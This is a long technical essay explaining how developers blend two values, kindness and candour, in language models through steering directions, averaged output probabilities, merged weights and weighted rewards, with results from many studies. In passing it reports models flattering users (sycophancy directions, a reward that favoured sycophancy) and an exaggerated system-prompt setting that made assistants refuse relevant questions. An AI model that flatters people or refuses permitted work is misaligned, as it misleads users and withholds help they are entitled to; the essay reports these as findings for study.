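|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Any perpendicular pair | 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
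| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.71 | 1.46 |

Adding "expert" therefore removes almost half of the push towards "concise", while adding "empathetic" increases the push towards "casual" by almost half. The developer could restore the pushes towards "expert" and "concise" to 1 by multiplying both directions by about 1.82. But their sum would then have a length of 1.91, and larger changes to the activations are more likely to make the text incoherent.

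As with embeddings, the sum points more towards the longer direction. In the same model, the longest personality trait direction was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. Different traits had the longest direction at different layers.

If the two directions also partly oppose each other, their sum can point away from the shorter one. Suppose the kindness direction has length 2.8, the candour direction has length 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.45. The total push along candour is then 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26, which is away from candour even though the developer added a candour direction.

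### Four ways to combine directions

Developers can try to correct for angles and lengths before adding. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared four methods using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They extracted directions for 36 writing styles, including formal tone, emojis, rhyme and sharp criticism. For each style, they found the layer (16 or 20) and strength that worked best on its own, then combined the styles in these ways:

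- Orthogonalised: remove the part of the second direction that lies along the first, then add the two at their own strengths.
- Different layers: add each direction at a separate layer.
- Tuned mean: multiply each direction by its own strength and take the average.
- Unit norm: rescale each direction to length 1, take the average, and multiply it by one shared strength.

The tuned mean and unit norm methods are midpoints in the blending formula, with w = 0.5. These are the results for two styles at once, with all scores out of 100:

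| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method scored at least 15 points lower on style than steering for one style at a time. The researchers treat coherence below 75 as a sign of problems, and only the unit norm method reached 75. At layer 16, it reached 75 partly because it left the styles weak, especially on Qwen. Giving the directions equal lengths also didn't make the styles equally strong. With unit norm at layer 20 on Qwen, the first style averaged 63.0 and the second 49.7.

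The first three methods are not fully separate alternatives. When two styles worked best at different layers, Subbiah and colleagues had to use the different-layers method, because orthogonalising and the tuned mean were impossible. They also didn't compare these methods with prompting, so their results don't show whether simply asking the model for both styles would work better.

Orthogonalising can make an imbalance worse. Removing the concise component from the expert direction raises the push towards "concise" from 0.55 to 1, but lowers the push towards "expert" from 0.55 to 0.35. Swapping the two directions reverses the result. A developer who removes the kindness component from an opposing candour direction therefore unintentionally favours kindness.

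Orthogonalising directions also can't fix a direction that represents the wrong thing. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that orthogonalising directions and limiting their strength reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it. Warmth and sycophancy separated poorly, probably because some example texts written to show one also showed the other. Kind replies to a bad short story are likely to have the same problem, since many of them flatter the writer.

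*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* explains that developers normally learn each direction from an unsteered model. If they then add the directions at different layers, the first changes the activations, and the second may no longer match its trait in later layers.

This doesn't always happen. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that adding two directions can work if each is applied at the layer where it works best. The language of a reply was easiest to change in earlier layers, and conciseness in the middle ones. The directions were nearly perpendicular, which may explain the success. It may also help that a reply can be short in any language, whereas making a sentence kinder often makes it less candid.

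Subbiah and colleagues also combined up to four styles in emails and summaries, choosing styles that suit each other. The styles became weaker with each addition, and with four, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2. Text from the unit norm method became more coherent, probably because the push shrank. The average of four perpendicular directions of length 1 has a length of 0.5, and each direction contributes a quarter of its original push. The researchers suggest raising the shared strength as the number of styles grows, which means retuning it each time.

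In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) tried to keep text coherent when steering a model with several directions at once. They removed the parts of those directions that lie outside the space ordinary activations mostly occupy.

### Rotating the activations

ORBIT, the method by Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates activations towards the chosen traits without changing the activations' length. It first builds a small space that contains the directions for all these traits. Then, at each token of the reply, it changes only the part of the activation that lies inside this space.

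Suppose the space has two dimensions, kindness and candour, and the part of the activation inside it is (−3, −4). The activation points away from kindness by 3 and from candour by 4. ORBIT uses these amounts as weights, so the target direction is (3, 4) divided by its length of 5, or (0.6, 0.8). It rotates the inside part to that direction, keeping its length, which gives (3, 4), then adds back the part outside the space. If the activation already points towards both traits, ORBIT leaves it unchanged. An optional step adds a small push for traits that are still weak.

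The researchers tested this on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five tones and five personality traits. A judge model scored each target from 0 to 10. These are the average scores for pairs on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Targets | No steering | Adding directions | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 |
| Two personality traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |

Coherence under ORBIT stayed within about three points of the unsteered model in both cases. ORBIT's advantage was less consistent with three tones, where ordinary addition scored slightly higher on two of the three models.

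On Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest of three tones fell by an average of 0.99 points under ORBIT, the same as under addition. Ghasemi and colleagues' conclusion that all the target traits improve together under ORBIT is therefore too strong.

Results also varied between pairs. For the opposed pair, ORBIT raised "concise" from 5.75 to 6.38 and "expert" from 7.50 to 7.69. Averaging two separate rotations raised them to 6.13 and 7.69, so most of the small gain didn't depend on ORBIT's shared space. The shared space mattered more for empathy and sycophancy. ORBIT raised empathy from 6.75 to 8.75 and sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44, while simpler combinations of rotations left sycophancy at about 2.

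A developer who wants tact would want to raise empathy and lower sycophancy. ORBIT can move traits in opposite directions. In one test, it raised "casual" from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered "expert" from 7.31 to 1.41, while coherence fell from 95 to 84. But that is close to a complete swap between two tones, and a blend needs intermediate levels of both.

ORBIT isn't designed to aim for a chosen mix of traits. In the example above, the target leaned towards candour because the activation was further from candour, and the mix could change at the next token. The algorithm includes a weight for each trait, but the paper describes using it only to set whether the trait is raised or lowered. A developer who wants 30% candour and 70% kindness would have to test whether other weights work.

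### Personality traits that add up

The best evidence for compositionality comes from Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*. They extracted ten directions from Qwen2.5 7B, two for each of the "Big Five" dimensions that psychologists use to describe personality. Agreeableness, for example, runs from self-interested to compassionate. They then added the directions for "inventive" and "nervous" and had a judge score the replies for both traits and for carelessness, which they hadn't targeted. The last row of the table adds the separate effects to the unsteered scores:

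| Direction added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Predicted for both | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |

The predictions are within a point of the results, even for the off-target effect. In another test, the researchers kept "outgoing" at strength 1 and varied "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. A developer could hope to vary kindness similarly without changing candour.

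However, neither pair involves much conflict, since an outgoing person can easily be compassionate and an inventive person can be nervous. Agreeableness scores were also near the top of the scale throughout, which left little room to detect an interaction.

The directions weren't all independent either. The cosine similarity was 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless". It was 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless", yet adding "nervous" raised carelessness by only 7.7 points, while adding "careless" itself raised it by 81. Cosine similarity can therefore be a poor guide to how much adding one trait will affect another in the model's replies.

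Some traits hardly responded to steering. The model already scored 93.5 for dependability, and neither a strength of 1 nor 2 raised this by a full point. Self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at a strength of 2, which the researchers attribute to safety training. For nervousness, a strength of 1 added 33 points and a strength of 2 added 84. The midpoint of a blend uses half of each direction, so even if two traits add up perfectly at full strength, it may produce much less than half of each effect.

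Feng and colleagues also give an example with conflicting traits. Elena, a public defender with urgent court deadlines, is invited to a team lunch. Without steering, the model declined warmly and said it was swamped with work. The researchers' system then added "dependable" at a strength of 1 and subtracted "outgoing" at 1 and "compassionate" at 0.5. The new reply began "Thanks, but I'll pass this time" and mentioned the urgent case files. It is still polite, but reducing compassion made it firmer. The system sets new strengths for every message, so the balance between traits can change from case to case instead of staying at one point between them.

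The study does compare steering with prompting for single traits. On Llama 3 8B, steering with the directions scored 9.60 out of 10 on average. A single-adjective prompt scored 8.39 and a longer description of the trait scored 9.43, so steering had only a small advantage over a fairly good prompt. Those tests don't show whether the advantage would hold when two traits are combined.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes that findings conflict on whether personality directions are independent. The study extracts a direction for the combination itself and checks how much of it the separate directions explain, which avoids assuming independence. A developer could do the same by comparing activations from tactful reviews with those from other reviews. If k and c explained little of the resulting direction, no choice of α and β could reproduce it.

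### Persona and task at one point in the model

Additivity can also appear inside the model without any steering. Eric Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". Xu recorded the activation at one layer and position for four versions of the prompt: a neutral persona and task, the new persona alone, the new task alone, and both. If persona and task combine by addition, then

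activation for both ≈ neutral activation + persona change + task change

Xu replaced the real activation for the combined prompt with this prediction and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed over ten tokens. A value of 0 means the probabilities are identical, and Xu treats values below about 0.1 as almost no change. At the last token of short prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the typical change was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.03 at layer 10, 0.37 at layer 14 and 1.37 at layer 18. Addition worked well in the early and middle layers and badly in later ones. The pattern was similar for the first two tokens of the reply, for longer personas and for two small Qwen models.

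A small change could mean that the prediction was accurate, or that this activation had little influence on the reply. A further test suggests that its influence on longer replies was indeed small. Xu looked for words typical of each persona, such as "reliability" for an engineer, in the first 80 tokens of 24 replies:

| Condition | Replies with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 16 of 24 |
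| Activation replaced by the sum | 14 of 24 |
| Persona change subtracted | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona change at that point made almost no difference because the model could still read the persona from the prompt through attention. Only deleting the persona's description removed its influence.

Xu then tried the reverse, replacing the persona's description with a neutral one and inserting the predicted activation at layer 14. The distance from the reply with the full persona fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the exact activation from the full prompt reduced it only to 2.64, so even a perfect prediction at one position couldn't replace the text. Inserting activations at several layers didn't help much either.

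This result applies most directly to experiments that blend two value descriptions at the last token and leave the earlier text in place, and less to steering methods that add a direction at every token of the reply. Even if the directions add accurately at one point, the whole review may not combine the two values.

It can only establish whether two descriptions interact at that point. A developer could record activations for a neutral prompt, for kindness, for candour and for both descriptions together, then check whether the combined shift from neutral matches the sum of the two separate shifts. A large mismatch that changes the model's output would suggest that the model responds to the combination in a way that neither description produces alone. It might be working out a tactful reply or dropping one of the values. A good match wouldn't rule out either outcome later in the review, when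 the model writes about the plot.

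## Blending output probabilities, model weights and training rewards

A developer who blends activations can't be sure what the remaining layers will do with the mixture. Blending output probabilities avoids this problem because no layers come after them. But the model has to run once with each description, which roughly doubles the computation, and the result depends on which kind of average the developer uses.

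### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Suppose a review so far ends with "The plot is" and only three words can come next. Under kindness, "great" has a probability of 0.90, "uneven" 0.09 and "poor" 0.01. Under candour, the figures for "great" and "poor" are swapped.

The arithmetic average of two probabilities p and q is the blending formula, (1 − w)p + wq. The geometric average multiplies them instead:

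p^(1 − w) × q^w

At the midpoint, "great" and "poor" each get √(0.90 × 0.01), or about 0.095, and "uneven" gets √(0.09 × 0.09), or 0.09. The developer then divides each result by their total, about 0.28, so that they add up to 1. This gives 34% each for "great" and "poor" and 32% for "uneven".

| w | Arithmetic: great | Arithmetic: uneven | Arithmetic: poor | Geometric: great | Geometric: uneven | Geometric: poor |
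|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 9% | 23% | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% | 34% | 32% | 34% |

An arithmetic average can never give a word a higher probability than both descriptions do, so "uneven" stays at 9%. Geometric averaging favours words that neither description makes very unlikely. It is the same as averaging the logits, and it matches the multiplicative mixtures that favoured a green fruit when researchers blended embeddings.

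Geometric averaging can't help with a yes-or-no question, though. If one description makes "yes" 99% likely and the other makes "no" 99% likely, both methods give each answer 50% at the midpoint.

### Why mixing word by word can splice two answers

Suppose the program uses the arithmetic average and draws "great". If a coin toss had picked one description for the entire review, we could now be 99% sure it had picked kindness, since 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01) is about 0.99. But the program makes a new average at every word, so candour still has half the weight when it picks the next one. The review could easily continue "great, but nothing happens in it". The result is sometimes balanced and sometimes contradictory.

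Geometric averaging also fails to account for later words when it is done word by word. Suppose a review can open with "I" or "Although", and both descriptions give each opening a probability of 0.5. After "I", kindness makes "loved it" 99% likely and candour makes "hated it" 99% likely. After "Although", both lead to the same tactful critique. A geometric average over whole reviews would choose the tactful critique 83% of the time. Averaging word by word chooses it only 50% of the time, because the program picks the opening before the disagreement over later words affects the average.

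The whole-review version has a strong justification in theory. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, studied models that developers had trained to earn a high reward, meaning a score for each reply, without drifting far from the original model. With the usual penalty for drifting, a perfectly trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to

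original probability × e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Take one model trained on a kindness reward and another trained on a candour reward. In their geometric average, the rewards in the exponents combine into

((1 − w) × kindness reward + w × candour reward) / β

This is the model the developer would have got by training on the weighted reward from the start. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives the same result. In both papers, the word-by-word version is only an approximation.

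The approximation worked fairly well in practice. Shi and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Combining the models' predictions beat averaging their weights for every pair of goals, and gave a 12.8% higher overall reward when all three goals counted equally. For harmlessness and humour, combining predictions did worse than retraining a model on the weighted reward. The guarantee doesn't extend to one model with two prompts, because that model hasn't been trained to give the best possible reply under either description.

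### Opposed personality prompts

Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, tested the method with two prompts and one model. The researchers, from the research institute SRI, used two formulas. Their "mixture" is the arithmetic average. Their "contrastive" formula is

softmax(P_A + λ(P_A − P_B))

where P_A and P_B are the model's predictions under prompts A and B. If these are logits, as is usual with softmax, this is geometric averaging with a weight of 1 + λ on prompt A. The endpoints are then λ = 0, which uses only prompt A, and λ = −1, which uses only prompt B.

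They first varied the Big Five personality traits one at a time. For each trait, they paired a prompt about it with a neutral prompt of irrelevant statements, such as an opinion about pineapple on pizza, rather than blending a high level of the trait with a low one. The paper gives correlations from 0.69 for openness to 0.83 for conscientiousness and extraversion. It is unclear what these measure, because the text describes them as correlations between λ and the trait score, but the table's caption says they are between the model's answers and the requested trait levels.

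The mixture tended to jump between extremes, while the contrastive formula changed the scores gradually. The example above could explain this. If the program always picks the most likely word, arithmetic averaging switches its choice directly from "great" to "poor" at w = 0.5. With geometric averaging, the program would pick "uneven" at the midpoint if that word's probability were only slightly higher, at 0.10, and the favourite's were 0.89.

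However, the researchers tested the two methods over different ranges. They varied the mixture from one endpoint to the other, but varied λ from −10 to 0, so nine tenths of the contrastive range lay beyond the neutral prompt. A gradual change over that range doesn't show that the change between the endpoints is gradual.

The same problem affects their dictator game, in which the model decides how much of $100 to give a coworker. This time the prompts did describe opposite extremes of a trait. The amount rose with λ for honesty-humility (correlation 0.74) and agreeableness (0.49) but not for emotionality (−0.03), the same order as in studies of people. But the researchers tested λ at −30, −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30. None of these is between the endpoints, so the results concern exaggerating a trait rather than blending two descriptions.

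Another of their experiments used two priorities that can conflict. In the cooperative board game Pandemic, one prompt emphasized tactics and the other emphasized relations with the other player. As Yeh and colleagues moved the weight towards tactics, the model followed the other player's suggestion less often (correlation −0.82). Each decision either followed the suggestion or didn't, so a steady decline across twelve scenarios could come from sudden switches at different weights, with no compromise in any single decision.

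### Going past an endpoint

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, used the contrastive formula to make a model follow its system prompt (the developer's standing instruction, which comes before the user's message) more closely. They subtracted the logits under a default prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", from those under the developer's prompt, then added α times the difference to the logits under the developer's prompt. Setting α to 0 gives the developer's prompt alone, and −1 would give the default alone. The reported settings start at 0 and go up, so they include no blends between the two prompts.

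These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of results is for following precise formatting instructions, and the other two are for a specialist assistant that should refuse questions outside its field:

| α | Instructions followed | Relevant questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 99% | 18% |
| 1 | 80% | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 77% | 44% | 81% |

At α = 1, all five models followed the formatting instructions better than at 0, by 1 to 9 percentage points. At α = 2, four of the five did worse than at 0. The assistant became better at refusing off-topic questions, but it also refused more of the relevant ones. The paper's figures show this drop in acceptance in all five models, although its text describes acceptance as stable.

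The short-story example shows how exaggeration can remove nuance. At w = 2, the formula squares each word's probability under candour and divides it by the word's probability under kindness. "Poor" rises from 90% to 99.9%, and "uneven" falls from 9% to 0.1%.

The choice of the other prompt also matters. Dong and colleagues replaced the default with a prompt describing the exact behaviour they wanted to avoid, answering every question whatever the assistant's role. At α = 2, Llama then accepted 97% of relevant questions and refused 55% of off-topic ones. By analogy, a developer who wants more candour should contrast the candour description with one that differs only in candour. Contrasting it with a generic prompt could exaggerate the length or formality of the reviews as well as their candour.

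### Averaging model weights

Instead of running two prompts, a developer can fine-tune (further train) one copy of the model to be kind and another to be candid, then average the two copies' weights.

Averaging weights may do nothing useful, because two networks can learn the same task with their weights arranged differently. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, argued that copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay close enough for averaging to work. They tested whether each averaged model earns at least the average of the original copies' rewards, weighted the same way. For example, if the kindness copy scores 10 for kindness and 2 for candour, and the candour copy scores the reverse, the midpoint should score at least 6 on both.

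The averaged models passed this test on tasks such as summarizing news and answering questions with LLaMA 7B, an early open model. Rame and colleagues also trained models directly on various weighted rewards and measured the area between each set of models and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Direct training did better than averaging on news summaries (0.340 versus 0.367), while averaging did slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186).

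These goals were fairly compatible, though. The rewards for the news summaries measured completeness and factual accuracy, and a good summary can have both. For several other tasks, both rewards just measured whether an answer was adequate. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about blending kindness with candour.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a simple example of how averaging can miss the best compromise. Imagine a model with only two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

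r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y. The kindness reward is highest at (1, 1) and the candour reward at (3, −1), so averaging the weights equally gives (2, 0). An even mix of the rewards is instead highest at (2, −0.6), because candour falls four times as fast as kindness when y moves away from its best value for each. At (2, 0), kindness scores −2 and candour −5. At (2, −0.6), they score −3.56 and −1.64, which is a better average. The averaged model therefore gives up too much candour, even though both models were weighted equally.

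One remedy is to mix the rewards before training. One copy trains on 60% kindness and 40% candour, and the other on the reverse. Averaging the two copies gives about (2, −0.58), which is almost ideal. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) supports a similar approach in real language models. It reports that merging copies trained on single goals often causes sharp trade-offs, and that training each copy on a mixture weighted towards its own goal keeps the copies compatible.

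Specialized copies of a model sometimes merge well. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model merged from specialists performed about as well as one trained on all the tasks together. But those specialists had learned different tasks from one benchmark, and a model can do one task without giving up another. Kindness and candour can conflict within the same review, so a model can't always satisfy both.

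### What happens along the path between two models

In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation Yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) blended the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models in proportions ranging from all of one model to all of the other. They trained two copies of Llama 2 7B for each of five attributes: simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. For politeness, one copy learned from polite text and the other from impolite text. The blended models wrote three continuations of each of 1,000 story prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each text had the attribute.

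All five scores rose smoothly with w. The rise was roughly linear for politeness, formality and simplicity, but sentiment and humour plateaued near one or both ends. The models between the endpoints predicted ordinary text at least as well as the worse endpoint. The trend continued past the endpoints to about w = −1 and w = 2. Beyond that, the text deteriorated and the scores became unpredictable.

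This is good evidence that averaging weights doesn't have to produce nonsense, but weaker evidence of compromise, because an average politeness score of 0.5 could come from polite and impolite texts in equal numbers. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also found that averaged models were generally closer to the original model than the endpoints were, so part of what looks like a midpoint may be the original model's usual behaviour.

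They then combined several attributes and found that most had little effect on each other. The exceptions included humour and formality when combined with simplicity, and formality when combined with sentiment and politeness. In these cases, a model trained for one attribute also scored highly on another, yet a mixture of the models could score lower on that attribute than the models themselves. The weight changes for politeness and humour also overlapped more than most. The scores behaved as expected until a correlated attribute's weight in the blend reached about 0.4 to 0.6. This is a problem for midpoints, which give each model a weight of 0.5.

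Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned copies for high and low levels of each Big Five trait and subtracted the original model's weights from each copy's, leaving ten "personality vectors". They then added different amounts of a vector to the original model. When they used one vector at a time, the amount added correlated with the trait score at above 0.9, and agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale.

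Combining vectors for all five traits was much less precise. The average correlation between the amount of each vector and its trait score fell to about 0.58. Randomly dropping half of each vector's changes and enlarging the rest, which reduces interference, raised it to 0.65. Prompting with trait adjectives, strengthened or softened by words such as "very" and "a bit", reached 0.83. On a separate measure based on the words in the models' self-descriptions, the best merging method and prompting had about equally weak correlations, at 0.30 and 0.29.

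The vectors overlapped because each also contained general changes from training on dialogue. Because of these shared changes, subtracting a low-trait vector, which should raise the trait, left all five scores below the original model's. Some replies included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". The problem would be smaller for a blend of kindness and candour, because (1 − w)a + wb keeps whatever the two weight changes share. But the blend would also keep anything else both copies learned from their training examples. If both sets of examples contained only short reviews, every setting of w would probably produce short reviews.

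### Turning a prompt into a weight change

Fine-tuning requires many examples of each value. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn a written instruction into a weight change. The method builds on an earlier proof that changing some of a model's weights can exactly reproduce the effect of part of a prompt. However, each token needs a different change.

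The researchers ran the model on example texts with and without the instruction, then found the single reusable change that best matched the differences. One part of this change is the average difference between the two runs, and developers make many steering vectors by computing this kind of average.

A single change only approximates the effect of the written instruction, and how closely depends on the task. On Gemma 3 1B, it matched the instruction perfectly for adding and multiplying numbers. When the model rewrote toxic comments, 6.2% of the rewrites were toxic, compared with 6.7% with the instruction. But it named a country's capital correctly only 48% of the time, compared with 79% with the instruction.

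A developer could turn the kindness and candour descriptions into weight changes this way and average them. Mazzawi and colleagues didn't try this, and value descriptions could be hard to capture in one fixed weight change. Following "Say exactly what you think" requires different words in a review of a dull plot than in a review of stiff dialogue, so a fixed change might capture a blunt tone but not the judgment behind it.

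### Blending the rewards before training

The developer can also set the balance between values before training, in the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to derive 329 behaviours from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. A judge model can score each behaviour separately, and they used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward for a reply is the weighted sum of its scores.

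Harsh feedback and soft feedback are separate items on this list. If a review of the short story flatters the writer in one paragraph and insults them in the next, a single scale from soft to harsh could give it a middle score. With two items, the review loses points for both faults, while a tactful critique loses few points for either. Gaebler and colleagues didn't test adjusting these two items.

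To get the starting weights, they asked each model to rank replies according to the constitution, then found the weights that best predicted the rankings. They then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring reply to each prompt from a fixed set, and fine-tuned the model on those replies. They repeated this at different settings with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones shifted all three models towards conservative answers, including on political topics that were not in the training data. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models both more helpful and more harmful, so a developer could choose how much harmfulness to accept for more helpfulness. The settings were mostly independent, but more weight on helpfulness also made some models more liberal.

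The sycophancy experiment is closest to the case of kindness and candour. Models rated poems and other texts after the user said they liked or disliked them. For Gemma, the starting weights rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy had its own weight, Gaebler and colleagues could see the mistake and correct it. Increasing the penalty brought the ratings for liked and disliked texts closer together in all three models. It had the same effect on written arguments, which the researchers had left out of training.

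The method needs a new round of fine-tuning for each setting, and it can train the model only on replies in the fixed set. If that set contains only flattery and blunt verdicts, the model never trains on a tactful review, whatever the weights. Even if the set includes a compromise, that reply may not score highest under any weighting.

### A model trained at the midpoint as a reference

A model trained on the weighted reward is still the best available reference for judging other blends. The developer defines the compromise by choosing how much each value counts, and training finds replies that score well by that measure. This doesn't assume that kindness and candour lie on a straight line in the embeddings, activations or weights. The reward also applies to whole replies, so it can penalize a review whose paragraphs contradict each other. If this model writes tactful reviews at w = 0.5 and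 an activation blend doesn't, the model can produce the compromise and the activation blend has failed to elicit it.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, made this comparison for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained versions of Alpaca 7B, an older open model, with the weight on helpfulness set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They also trained reference models at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tried to match these without further training. One way was to use the model with the nearest weight, from either the full set of six or a smaller set of three. The other was to average the weights of the two neighbouring models. The table shows the average differences from the reference models, in the units of the reward models that scored the replies:

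| Method | Gap in helpfulness | Gap in harmlessness | Comparisons with no detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 | 2 of 10 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 | 1 of 8 |
| Average of two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 | 5 of 10 |

Averaging had the smallest combined gap, but it didn't reliably match direct training, and its helpfulness score was far off at 0.9. This was also an easy test, because the neighbouring models were only 0.2 apart and had usually been trained on mixed rewards. A developer who averages a pure kindness model with a pure candour model is combining models from opposite ends of the range.

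Tsoi and Dönmez trained each reference model only once, so some of the gaps could be due to chance. In a related experiment, their models wrote long, repetitive replies, and two goals seemed to conflict. When the researchers limited repetition, the scores for both goals rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so at least part of the conflict came from how the program had picked words.

All these comparisons also rely on average scores, so a developer would still need to read individual reviews from both the reference and the blend. Training a reference at w = 0.5 makes a blend unnecessary at that setting, but it can show whether the blending method is accurate enough to use at 0.3 or 0.7.
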